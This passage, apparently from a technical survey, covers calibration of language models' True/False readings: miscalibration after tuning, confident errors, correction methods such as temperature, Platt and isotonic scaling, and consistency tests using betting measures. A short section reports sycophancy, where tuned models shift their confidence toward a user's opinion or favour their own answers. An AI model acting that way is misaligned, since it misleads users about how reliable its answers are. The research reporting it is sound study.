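*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models, using base and tuned versions of Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The test used about 6,000 simple statements in each of eight languages, on subjects such as cities and chemical elements, and about half of them were true. It computed P(True) both as the probability of "True" alone and as a reading, which divides that probability by the total for "True" and "False". Averaged over models and languages, the division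 lowered ECE from 0.339 to 0.206 and the Brier score from 0.379 to 0.269, and raised AUROC from 0.591 to 0.694. That is a large gain for one line of code, but a Brier score of 0.269 is still worse than the 0.25 that comes from always predicting 0.5.

The average hides a difference between the set-ups:

| Set-up (divided reading) | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, without template | 0.182 | 0.240 | 0.782 |
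| Tuned, without template | 0.197 | 0.246 | 0.751 |
| Tuned, with template | 0.239 | 0.320 | 0.550 |

An AUROC of 0.550 looks suspiciously low for statements this easy. In the same set-up, the probability of "True" alone had an ECE of 0.499 and a Brier score of 0.497, almost exactly the scores from assigning every statement a probability of zero. The tuned models were probably putting most of their probability on some other token, perhaps the letter of the option, which could also happen with LM-Polygraph's prompt. If so, the readings in the last row come from a tiny answer mass, and part of the apparent damage from tuning comes from the measurement. The gap between the first two rows, 0.782 against 0.751, is a fairer estimate of how tuning affected the ranking.

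Srey and colleagues also tried the reverse, measuring how likely the statement is after an opening such as "The following statement is factually true:" and after the matching "false" version. They then applied the sigmoid to the difference in average log-probability per token. The ECE was much lower (0.115) and the AUROC was the same (0.689). The lower ECE is less impressive than it sounds because most of the values lie close to 0.5, which is reflected in the Brier score of 0.241.

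### Readings in several languages

In these multilingual results, the divided reading has an ECE of 0.236 in English and 0.163 in both Hindi and Thai. The ECE is lower in Hindi and Thai because the readings are less extreme, not because they are more trustworthy. They separate true statements from false ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.640 in Hindi and 0.628 in Thai, compared with 0.744 in English.

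When a model judges its own answer, the question, the answer and the instruction asking for the judgement may each be in a different language. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) varied each of these separately across six languages, keeping each answer fixed while they changed the language of the instruction. They took about 6.2 million readings from ten tuned open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

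Calibration was poor everywhere. The average ECE was 0.270 on questions about the cultures of the six language areas, 0.287 on trivia and 0.369 on a translated version of MMLU. The Brier scores were 0.274, 0.287 and 0.377, and predicting the same constant probability every time would have done better on all three. The AUROCs were respectable, at 0.799, 0.822 and 0.691, so here too the readings were better for ranking statements than for estimating the probability that each was true.

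Changing only the language of the instruction moved the average ECE by up to 0.04 and the AUROC by at most 0.02. French instructions gave the lowest ECE on all three datasets. When the answer was in the same language as the question or the instruction, AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.03 on the culture and trivia questions, but calibration did not improve.

The reading for a single statement can change by much more than these averages. One model correctly answered in French that the Great Fire of London took place from 2 to 6 September 1666. Its reading for that answer was 1.00 under English or French instructions, 0.18 under Korean, 0.03 under Japanese, 0.0001 under Chinese and practically zero under Hindi. The scored words were the English "True" and "False" every time. This is an extreme case, which Yeom and colleagues picked because it had the widest range among about a hundred they checked. Still,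 whether the model knows the date does not depend on the language of the instructions, and a single reading would not have revealed that the result did.

Yeom and colleagues also show how much a calibration figure depends on the labels. An automated judge marked 66 per cent of a sample of the MMLU answers as correct, while human reviewers accepted 38 per cent. The judge's labels would make overconfident readings look much better calibrated than they are, so the team scored those answers by matching the option letter instead.

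### Why models affirm the answer in the prompt

One of the ten models, Qwen3-8B, had a median reading of 1.000 on its own answers to the culture questions with English instructions, although only 50.2 per cent of those answers were right. Several causes could produce this, and they need different remedies.

The simplest explanation is that asking a model to check its own answer adds little information. If the model has learned a false association strongly enough to answer with it, the same association will support that answer when the model judges it. This would happen even if the model had no bias towards agreeing, and rewording the prompt will not fully fix it.

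The reading depends on whose turn contains the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer to the same question either in the model's own earlier turn or in the user's message. The reading was higher in the model's own turn for all six models, by 0.158 on average, ranging from 0.070 for Qwen3 30B to 0.312 for Gemma 3 4B. The ECE was also worse there, by 0.098 on average. Since the content is identical, knowledge can't explain the difference. It is therefore better to put the answer to be judged in the user's message.

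This habit probably comes from tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models, the networks that score replies during tuning, preferred confident replies whether or not they were right. Kalai and colleagues point to the tests that developers optimize for, most of which give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a confident guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also point to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained on human feedback to shift their confidence towards the user's opinion. Sycophancy is a reason to present the answer as a candidate, not as something the user believes.

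A general bias toward "Yes" is another possible explanation, but the evidence is mixed. Survey researchers call the human version acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study that looked for it in language models and found no consistent pattern. But that study made its questions yes/no by adding phrases like "don't you agree", so it is unclear what a "yes" means. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models are strongly biased toward yes and others toward no, including current models that reason before answering. Qwen3.8-27B seems to lean toward no, since its readings for a statement and its negation mostly summed to less than one in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

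A model's readings may be too high because it favors the word Yes or because it favors its own answers. To tell which, we can first average its readings on statements by other people, half of them true. This average should be about 0.5, and an average of 0.7 means that the model leans toward yes. If the average is about 0.5 but the average on the model's own answers is far above its accuracy, the model favors its own answers. Scoring the true and false statements separately also helps, because a model that nearly always answers yes can have a decent average accuracy. For this reason, the inference benchmark uses the lower of a model's accuracies on yes-questions and no-questions.

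### Errors with high readings

A false statement with a reading of 0.55 does little harm in most applications, because a person will check it or a filter will drop it. A false statement with a reading of 0.97 is accepted, and if the readings serve as labels, it enters the training data labeled as true.

Such errors barely change the ECE. Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements fall in a bin where the readings average 0.98, and 20 of them are false. The gap between the average reading and the fraction that are true is 0.18, but the bin holds only a tenth of the data, so it adds just 0.018 to the ECE. Someone who keeps only those 100 statements still gets 20 false ones, ten times the 2 that the readings imply.

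The best count of confident errors uses the likelihood of the model's answer instead of a Yes/No reading. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters 22,267 factual questions, before and after tuning, and counted the wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 such answers. The tuned models each gave between 560 and 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many.

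That ratio somewhat overstates the problem, because tuned models are also sure of many more right answers. Calculated from the same counts, the share of answers above 0.95 that were wrong was about 3 to 4 per cent for the base models, which is what a calibrated model should have. It was 11 per cent for the best two tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B) and 23 to 26 per cent for the other three. The chat template accounts for some of this, but the three tuned models that Huang and colleagues tried with the base models' plain prompt still made 4 to 14 times as many such errors as the base models did.

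Asking the question again doesn't reliably expose these errors. Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question the tuned models had confidently got wrong, and 68 per cent of the errors came back as the same wrong name.

*Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports figures for P(True) itself. It counts a wrong answer as a "delusion" if its reading is above the average reading of the right answers. On trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B got 29 per cent of its answers wrong, and 35 per cent of those errors were delusions. Llama 3.3 70B got only 17 per cent wrong, but 78 per cent of those errors were delusions.

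The 78 per cent needs care because, when most readings are close to 1, a few right answers with low readings pull the average down, and almost everything else lies above it, including errors. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the count with each reading replaced by its rank, and the share fell to 31 per cent. A reading with no information would give about 50 per cent, so P(True) is informative. Requiring high agreement among repeated answers as well as a high P(True) cut the unranked share for Qwen2.5 72B from 72 to 34 per cent. When asked to reconsider, the models kept these wrong answers more often than other wrong answers.

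Gaps in knowledge explain only some of the errors. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models give wrong answers with high certainty even on questions where a separate test shows that they know the right answer. *HACK* (2025) found that 9 to 43 per cent of the errors models make despite knowing the answer come with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

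### When a raw reading is good enough

The readings are best calibrated when a large base model judges statements it did not write, with worked examples in the prompt. Both strong results above, the 52B model on BIG-Bench and the base version of Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, used a large base model and answers it had not written. A tuned model's readings are reasonable for ranking statements by how likely they are to be true, but they are poor estimates of the probability that any one statement is true.

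Calibration depends on the share of statements that are true. Suppose that on a set where half are true, statements with a reading of 0.8 are true 80 per cent of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. In another source, with the same kinds of statements but only a tenth of them true, the odds fall by a factor of nine, to 0.44 to 1, and statements with a reading of 0.8 are true about 31 per cent of the time. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false statements between 10 and 90 per cent, the ECE of their turned-round measure rose from about 0.1 to 0.4 at the extremes. Good calibration on a balanced benchmark is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on doubtful claims picked out for checking.

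The tests of current tuning methods cover open models of up to 72 billion parameters, most of them far smaller, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems now in use. A user can easily check calibration by taking 200 statements with readings above 0.9, from the source that the readings will be used on, and having someone establish which are true. If the readings are well calibrated, more than 90 per cent should be true. If only 75 per cent are, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out good calibration.

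## Correcting a miscalibrated reading

Most corrections leave the model unchanged and replace its reading, say 0.98, with an estimate of how often statements with that reading are true. The estimate usually requires statements already labelled true or false. The simplest correction fits a single parameter to a few dozen of them, and the most demanding retrains the model on thousands.

### Dividing the gap by a temperature

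Temperature scaling divides the gap between the two logits, Y − N, by a positive number T before applying the sigmoid:

corrected reading = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Y − N) / T))

A reading of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1, so the gap between the Yes and No logits is ln 49, or 3.89. Dividing the gap by a temperature of T = 2.5 reduces it to 1.56 and the reading to 0.83. The same temperature changes 0.60 to 0.54 and 0.02 to 0.17. A temperature below 1 makes readings more extreme.

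The best T minimizes the sum, over the labelled statements, of the negative logarithm of the corrected probability of the right label. Brom shows that this sum is a convex function of 1/T, so a simple search will find the best value. The fit fails if every labelled statement is already on the right side of 0.5, because the sum then keeps falling as T approaches 0, which would send every reading to 0 or 1. The labelled set should therefore include some hard statements.

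Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed the calibration of their models trained on human feedback by setting the temperature to 2.5, and the same value worked on three tests. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct.

Temperature scaling still works on many newer models. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reads decisions from the option tokens of open tuned models, much as one reads Yes and No. On a two-option question about whether a text contained a prompt injection (an instruction planted to hijack a model), temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of eight models from 0.170 to 0.095. On a benchmark of 213 mixed decisions, it lowered the ECE of seven of the eight models, in one case from 0.263 to 0.114. The ECE of the eighth, Granite 3.3 8B, rose from 0.270 to 0.301, although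 a change that small could be chance.

Dividing every gap by the same positive number keeps the statements in the same order, so AUROC stays the same, and no reading crosses 0.5. If the readings carry little information, the best temperature moves them all close to 0.5. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, fitted a temperature to Llama 3.2 3B's stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.510. The best T was 17.6, which put every value between 0.44 and 0.56. The ECE fell from 0.170 to 0.047, but the Brier score of 0.250 was still worse than the 0.244 from giving every answer the same probability.

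A single temperature also fails when the model is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, studied Laya, a small open model that returns a probability for each option in a list. Its average confidence was 0.22 too high on questions with 12 options and 0.05 too low on those with three to five. Using one temperature for all questions raised the ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, while using a separate temperature for each type of question lowered it to 0.039. With Yes/No readings, the groups to check are the sources of the statements, their subjects and the forms of question. Unlike a single temperature, separate temperatures can change how statements from different groups rank against each other, though not the ranking within a group.

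### Removing a lean toward Yes or No

Since a temperature leaves 0.5 where it is, it can't correct a model that says Yes too readily. That takes a shift, which subtracts a constant b from the gap:

corrected reading = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Y − N − b)))

With b = 1, a reading of 0.73 becomes 0.50 and a reading of 0.95 becomes 0.87.

Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested 16 open models from four families for a lean toward Yes or No. They wanted to learn whether acquiescence bias in people comes from social pressure or just from the language people hear. They used about 2,100 general-knowledge questions ("Does an iguana bask in the sun?") and about 2,050 questions about a one-sentence scene, with Yes correct as often as No. They measured a model's lean as its share of Yes answers minus its share of No answers.

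Many models leaned toward one answer, but it wasn't always Yes. With no instructions or examples, all four families leaned toward Yes on the general-knowledge questions, but three of them leaned toward No on the scenes. Changing the prompt could also reverse the direction, so a value of b measured on one dataset and prompt may be wrong for another. On average, tuned models leaned less than their base versions.

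Bhatt and Ivanova tried two ways of estimating b. The first reads the Yes and No logits with no question at all, right after the marker that begins a text. This was unreliable: in one setting it removed only 56 per cent of the average lean, and in another it reversed the lean at about full strength. The second takes the average gap over other questions from the same dataset. It removed between 91 and 106 per cent of the lean and raised average accuracy by 1 to 7 per cent of its original value. (Anyone copying the method should subtract the average gap. The paper's text has the sign the other way round, which would double the lean.)

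The second method needs no labels, but it assumes that half the right answers are Yes. If only a tenth of the statements are true, a good model's average gap should be well below zero, and subtracting it would push the probabilities of false statements above 0.5. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with a related correction, which divides each option's probability by a power of the model's average probability for that option. It raised average accuracy on the prompt-injection question from 73.3 to 76.2 per cent, but on a much larger test of 46,320 decisions it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 68.0 to 65.0 per cent. It is safer to estimate b on a small set in which you know that half the statements are true.

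Asking twice with the options swapped, as recommended earlier for letters, removes a bias toward one position. If the gap is c + d in one order and c − d in the other, where d is the bias, the average is c. Averaging a statement's reading with one minus the reading of its negation can similarly cancel a bias toward Yes. Both methods require a second run of the model but no labels.

With labels, you can fit the temperature and the shift together using Platt scaling, which replaces the gap with a(Y − N) + b and chooses a and b to minimize the same sum of logarithms. It keeps the ranking as long as a is positive. On small sets where the readings separate true from false almost perfectly, a can become huge (Khan and Misri saw 79,820), so the fitting code should limit the size of each step.

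### Learning the whole curve

Fitting a temperature and a shift limits the correction to one family of curves. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher reading never means a lower chance of truth, and it finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the labels.

The ten invented readings that illustrated ECE earlier were 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.65, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95. The statements at 0.35, 0.70 and 0.95 are true, as are both statements at 0.90.

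1. Sort the statements by reading and write 1 for true and 0 for false. This gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, replace both with their average. The 1 at 0.35 and the 0 at 0.65 both become 0.5, and so do the values at 0.70 and 0.85.
3. Repeat, averaging over whole blocks, until the values never fall. Here they are already in order: 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.

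Readings up to 0.25 now become 0, those from 0.35 to 0.85 become 0.5, and those from 0.90 become 1. The curve fits these ten statements perfectly but is clearly too confident for new ones, because three true statements in a row don't show that everything above 0.90 is true. In Khan and Misri's smallest group, with 25 items, isotonic regression returned exactly 0 or 1 every time. Across all their groups, its average ECE was 0.000 on the items used to fit it and 0.108 when they corrected each item with a curve fitted to other items. Clipping the output to between 0.02 and 0.98 limits this overconfidence.

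A Venn-Abers predictor deals with this problem by fitting the curve twice for each new statement. Suppose the new statement has a reading of 0.92.

1. Add it to the ten as a false statement and fit the curve. It comes after the two true statements at 0.90, so the three are averaged to 2/3. Call this p0.
2. Add it as a true statement instead and fit again. The result, p1, is 1.
3. If a single number is required, use p = p1 / (1 − p0 + p1), which is 1 / (1 − 0.67 + 1), or 0.75.

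The distance between p0 and p1 shows how much the answer depends on one label, and it shrinks as labelled statements accumulate. If the labelled statements and the new one come from the same source in random order, the number computed with the new statement's correct label is guaranteed to be calibrated. Nobody knows in advance which of the two numbers that is, and the guarantee doesn't extend to the combined number.

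*Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (Giovannotti and Gammerman, 2024) tried this on the chat version of Llama 2 7B with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. It used about 2,540 questions to fit the correction and 10,156 to test it. Venn-Abers gave a low ECE at every temperature except those below 1, with or without a leading space in the answer tokens. The AUROC barely changed. Without Venn-Abers, the best temperature with leading spaces was about 1.8 for the raw probability of "Yes" and about 33 for the reading. A temperature of 33 turns a reading of 0.999 into 0.55, so the low ECE there may only mean that the readings were all nearly the same.

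The steadiness across temperatures is expected, because changing the temperature of a two-answer reading doesn't change the order of the statements, and isotonic regression, which Venn-Abers relies on, uses only that order. The result shows that you can skip the search for a temperature if you have a couple of thousand labels, but not that Venn-Abers would beat a temperature fitted to the same labels.

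### Comparing an answer with its rivals

No curve fitted to single readings can tell apart two answers that both have a P(True) of 0.9. If the model affirms nearly every answer it sees, the useful information may be in how much more strongly it affirms one than another. Hedna and colleagues therefore also measure P(True) for rival answers to the same question. In a multiple-choice test these are the other options, and for open questions the model writes four plausible alternatives. Their formula is

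normalized P(True) = exp(P(answer) / τ) / [exp(P(answer) / τ) + sum over rivals of exp(P(rival) / τ)]

where P is P(True) and τ is a temperature chosen for each model. With P as a plain probability, this can't produce the published numbers. At the setting for Llama 3.1 8B, τ = 3, an answer with a P(True) of 1 and three rivals at 0 would get only 0.32, while the paper reports values far above that. The code presumably uses the logarithm of P(True), or its logit. With the logarithm and τ = 1, the formula is simply the answer's share of the total. An answer at 0.9 with rivals at 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 gets 0.9 / 2.0, or 0.45.

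Normalizing lowered the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.161 to 0.065 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.694, so unlike a temperature, it can improve the ranking. It requires running the model once for each candidate, and it makes sense only if exactly one candidate is right. With τ = 1.5, the same model's ECE was 0.169, slightly worse than without normalizing, so in practice you need some labels to choose τ.

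Hedna and colleagues then used the normalized value to train the model's stated confidence. The model states its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, each standing for a band of ten percentage points, and c is the average of the band midpoints weighted by the digits' probabilities. If c* is the normalized P(True), the training target is

target = c + 0.5 × (c* − c, limited to between −0.15 and 0.15)

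and the loss is the squared difference between c and the target. If the model states 0.90 and the normalized value is 0.45, the limited difference is −0.15 and the target is 0.825. The small steps keep one bad value of c* from doing much harm. Training changes only small matrices added to the network, about 0.02 per cent of its size or less, while an unchanged copy of the model supplies c*. It happens in bursts of 50 questions, when a detector notices that the type of question has changed, and skips questions where c and c* are already close.

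The test was a stream of 2,000 questions on mathematics, general knowledge, science and popular misconceptions. Each cell gives the ECE and then the Brier score, and the last column is the Brier score from giving every answer the same probability:

| Model | Stated, before | Stated, after training | Normalized P(True) | Normalized, with fitted temperature | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 / 0.292 | 0.050 / 0.241 | 0.065 / 0.223 | 0.029 / 0.218 | 0.244 |
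| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 / 0.258 | 0.083 / 0.222 | 0.120 / 0.211 | 0.108 / 0.208 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 / 0.314 | 0.056 / 0.254 | 0.141 / 0.259 | 0.037 / 0.233 | 0.250 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 / 0.275 | 0.110 / 0.251 | 0.154 / 0.227 | 0.059 / 0.205 | 0.222 |

Training cut the ECE by 56 to 78 per cent, but the trained confidence only narrowly beats the constant on the two Llama models and doesn't beat it on the others. AUROC fell for three of the four models, to 0.521 for Phi. Normalized P(True) with a temperature fitted to labels has the best Brier score every time, so it is the better choice for anyone who has labels and can read the logits. The training is for when the model has to state a usable number by itself.

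The trained confidence also depends heavily on the quality of the target. When Hedna and colleagues replaced normalized P(True) with the agreement among ten sampled answers, the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B rose to 0.432. For Qwen 2.5 3B, normalized P(True) was worse than the stated confidence at every τ they tried, so it was not a useful training target.

### Training against a proper score

If labels are plentiful and the weights are available, the model itself can learn to give calibrated probabilities, as long as the training score doesn't reward exaggeration. Suppose a statement has a 0.7 chance of being true, and the model's reward is the probability it gave to the outcome. A reading of 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.58 (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a reading of 1 gets 0.70. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so it favors the reading of 0.7, which has an average penalty of 0.21, compared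 with 0.30 for a reading of 1.

The logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper. Ordinary fine-tuning on the words "Yes" and "No" already uses it. It penalizes confident errors much more than the Brier score does. A reading of 0.999 on a false statement gives a penalty of 6.9, compared with at most 1 under the Brier score, so a few wrong labels can have a large effect.

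Training with a proper score rewards calibration only on the training data. Kadavath and colleagues used the logarithmic score to train a 52B model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. When trained only on trivia questions, the model had a Brier score of 0.151 on new trivia questions but 0.431 on a test of completing passages, much worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 0.5. Adding passages, arithmetic and code to the training data lowered its Brier score on the passage test to 0.108.

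Calibration is a central goal in training typed-decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option instead of writing a reply. Laya's training code combines several proper scoring rules into a reward. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, goes through a reinforcement-learning stage aimed at calibration, but TypeSafe hasn't published the reward. In October 2026 Brom audited both models on spoken-style requests in English and Portuguese, each with five possible intents.

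Jev was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.019 in English and 0.020 in Portuguese. The ECE of Laya's released versions ranged from 0.051 to 0.232, even though its training used proper scores. The worst version was underconfident, and a temperature of 0.40 lowered its ECE to 0.022. Fine-tuning Laya on 11,274 labelled requests in Portuguese gave an ECE of 0.018 before any temperature scaling.

Brom also tested TypeSafe's statement that outcomes with probability 1.0 should occur 100 per cent of the time. In Portuguese, 724 of the 728 answers that Jev gave with probability 1.00 were right (99.5 per cent). Jev rounds to two decimals, so a reported 1.00 can be any probability from 0.995 up, and a calibrated model would get about the same share right.

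A model can have a low overall calibration error and still be poorly calibrated on some groups of questions. After temperature scaling, the multilingual version of Laya had an ECE of 0.045 in Portuguese, but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. ECE is biased upward in small groups, which explains some of that difference, but probably not most of it. Scoring one question at a time also doesn't make related answers agree. Li and colleagues found that the sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from one by 0.064 on average.

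### Choosing a correction

The choice of method depends mostly on the number of labels. In Khan and Misri's tests, temperature scaling worked with about 10 labelled items per group, Platt scaling with 20, and isotonic regression with 80. Platt scaling began to do better than temperature scaling at about 40 items, and with 320 its average ECE was 0.046, compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. The items were synthetic and labelled by another language model, so real data may well need more labels. A reasonable plan is to use temperature scaling with a few dozen labels, Platt scaling with a hundred or more, and Venn-Abers with a thousand or more. If the readings lean toward Yes or No, Platt scaling is worth trying with fewer labels. Without any labels, the readings are best used only for ranking.

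Someone who only needs a cut-off for accepting statements can skip the correction and choose the cut-off directly from labelled data. When Khan and Misri aimed for a 10 per cent error rate, separate cut-offs for each group on the uncorrected probabilities accepted 45.4 per cent of items, and a single cut-off after correction accepted 46.3 per cent. The cut-off should leave a margin for chance. Brom found that when the lowest cut-off whose observed accuracy met the target was used, accuracy fell below the promised level too often in 147 of 190 evaluations. Under the Bayesian rule Brom tested, promising 95 per cent accuracy requires at least 58 accepted items with no errors, and promising 99 per cent requires at least 298.

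All the curve-fitting methods work on numbers from a closed model, unless the numbers are too coarse. For example, about three quarters of Jev's answers put exactly 1.00 on one option, and temperature scaling can't change a probability of 1. You can still replace 1.00 with the observed frequency of correct answers, such as 724/728. With access to the weights, you can also fine-tune the model, which can improve the ranking as well as the calibration but takes far more labels. In four other domains, Brom's fine-tuned Laya needed between 250 and 8,000 labels to come within two percentage points of Jev's accuracy, and on one, a set of political claims, it never did.

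All of these corrections can fail when the statements change. Khan and Misri fitted temperatures on six of their seven datasets and tested them on the seventh. This improved 21 of 33 versions of Laya, compared with 31 when the fitting and test items came from the same mixture. In Brom's audit, a cut-off chosen in English to give Jev 95 per cent accuracy achieved that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other language settings. If you expect a shift, it helps to test the correction on a whole source left out of the fit, and to label a fresh sample whenever a new source arrives.

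If the share of true statements changes but the kinds of statements stay the same, the corrected readings can be adjusted exactly. The odds of each reading are multiplied by the new odds that a statement is true, divided by the old odds, as in the earlier example of a source where only a tenth of the statements are true.

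## Testing whether readings of related statements agree

A consistency test needs no labels, so it works even on questions nobody can answer yet. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, used it on forecasts of stock returns ten years ahead. If the readings are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

### Writing the questions

Most tests use the rules below, where p(A) is the reading for statement A. The examples are about a picture by a single artist.

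| Relation | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | "Vermeer painted it" and "Vermeer did not paint it" |
| Exhaustive alternatives | p(A) + p(B) + p(C) = 1 | Vermeer, de Hooch, or someone else painted it |
| Disjunction | p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) | "Either Vermeer or de Hooch painted it" (the last term is 0 here) |
| Implication | p(A) ≤ p(B) if A implies B | "Vermeer painted it" and "A Dutch artist painted it" |
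| Paraphrase | p(A) = p(A′) | "Vermeer painted it" and "It is the work of Vermeer" |
| Total probability | p(X) = p(A) p(X given A) + p(not A) p(X given not A) | X is "It comes from Delft" and A is "Vermeer painted it" |

To read p(B given A), you add A to the prompt as a supposition and then ask about B. The readings for a conjunction should satisfy p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A).

The prompt has to make clear how the statements are related. Li and colleagues began every question with a paragraph that defined three labels and stated that exactly one applied. Without that paragraph, two labels could reasonably both fit, and readings that sum to more than 1 would not be a mistake. People also rarely use "if" the way logic textbooks do, so Dragonevskiy treated the large violations measured for statements of the form "if A, then B" as exploratory.

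You can test negation without the word "not". Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, wrote questions about small worlds with exactly two outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. Three small models gave inconsistent probabilities for the two colours, so trouble with "not" can't fully explain the inconsistency. Using an explicit "not" made the inconsistency larger for Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B but smaller for Gemma 3 4B.

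Each question should go in its own conversation, because a model that sees several related questions together can make its answers match. The open model GPT-OSS-120B stated almost perfectly consistent probabilities when Andrews and Sarkar put 14 related events in one prompt, but not when they put one event in each prompt.

Leaving out statements that are obviously true or false also helps, because most of the rules hold almost automatically when every probability is near 0 or 1. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) kept only questions whose correct probabilities were between 0.1 and 0.9.

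### Measuring the violation

For a negation pair with readings s and n,

signed violation = s + n − 1

absolute violation = |s + n − 1|

Both the average signed violation and the average absolute violation are worth reporting. Suppose a model gives 0.7 and 0.6 to one statement and its negation, and 0.2 and 0.5 to another statement and its negation. The signed violations, each the sum of the pair minus 1, are +0.3 and −0.3, which average to zero, while the absolute violations average 0.3. When the two averages are about the same size, the model has a steady lean toward Yes or No. When the signed average is much smaller in size, the errors go both ways, and subtracting a constant won't fix them. If A implies B, p(A) should not exceed p(B), so the violation is p(A) − p(B) when that is positive and zero otherwise.

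The same-side rate is the share of pairs in which both readings are above 0.5 or both are below it. In these pairs, someone who accepts statements with readings above 0.5 would accept both a statement and its negation, or reject both.

Repeating a question can give a slightly different reading, and this noise produces violations by itself. Li and colleagues therefore asked each question twice and computed

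noise floor = average of |(s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2

where the subscripts mark the first and second asking. A difference between two noisy sums varies √2 times as much as a single sum, hence the division. The result is the average violation that a perfectly consistent model with the same amount of noise would show.

An open model's logits barely change between runs, so almost any negation violation will exceed the run-to-run noise. Comparing the violation with the effect of a paraphrase is a stricter test. If paraphrasing a statement moves its reading by 0.1, a negation violation of 0.1 may only show that the model is sensitive to wording. Imel and Qi made this comparison and found negation violations two to ten times as large as the changes from paraphrasing.

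With sampled answers, averaging the answers and then computing the violation can give a different result from computing the violation for each pair of answers and then averaging. Imel and Qi give the example of two answers that are each 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance. Their averages are both 0.5, which is consistent, but individual pairs violate consistency by 0.3 on average.

### The betting measure

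An absolute violation measures inconsistency with only one rule. To score a whole set of statements with a single number, we can use the profit a bettor could guarantee, as in the earlier example with two tickets.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3.8-27B gave an average probability of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment". If each probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 when the statement is true, a bettor could buy both tickets for 0.53 and collect 1 whichever statement was true, for a guaranteed profit of 0.47. To compare sets of different sizes, Andrews and Sarkar limit the tickets' total face value to 1. The bettor then buys two tickets that pay 0.5 each, and the profit is 0.235.

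This profit also equals the distance to the nearest consistent readings, measured by the largest change to any one reading. Here the nearest consistent readings are 0.345 and 0.655, and both readings move by 0.235. For a negation pair, the profit is always half the absolute violation, so papers that use the betting measure report values half as large as the absolute violation for the same readings.

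The calculation for any set of statements has four steps:

1. List every combination of true and false that the logical relations allow.
2. Give each statement a stake, positive for buying a ticket and negative for selling one, with sizes that add up to at most 1.
3. For each combination, add up stake × (outcome − reading), where the outcome is 1 or 0.
4. Choose the stakes that make the lowest of these totals as high as possible.

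The last step is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. In one case from Andrews and Sarkar, a model's stated probabilities were 0.4000 that a stock return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the adjacent range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. Buying a third of a ticket on each range and selling a third of a ticket on the two combined guarantees a profit of 0.011.

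The linear program can find inconsistencies that pairwise checks miss. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each vote for one of two candidates, and a model gives a probability of 0.9 to each of the statements "Ana and Ben vote differently", "Ben and Carl vote differently" and "Ana and Carl vote differently". Any two of these readings are consistent. But at most two of the statements can be true, so someone who sells all three tickets collects 2.70 and pays out at most 2.

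The number of combinations can double with each added statement, and Dragonevskiy notes that the full check is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large set. Testers therefore use small groups of statements. Adding a statement to a group can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so two models can be compared only on the same statements.

Other distances give more weight to readings near 0 and 1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a bookmaker whose payments depend on the logarithms of the prices. For a negation pair the profit is

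−2 log(√(s(1 − n)) + √((1 − s)n))

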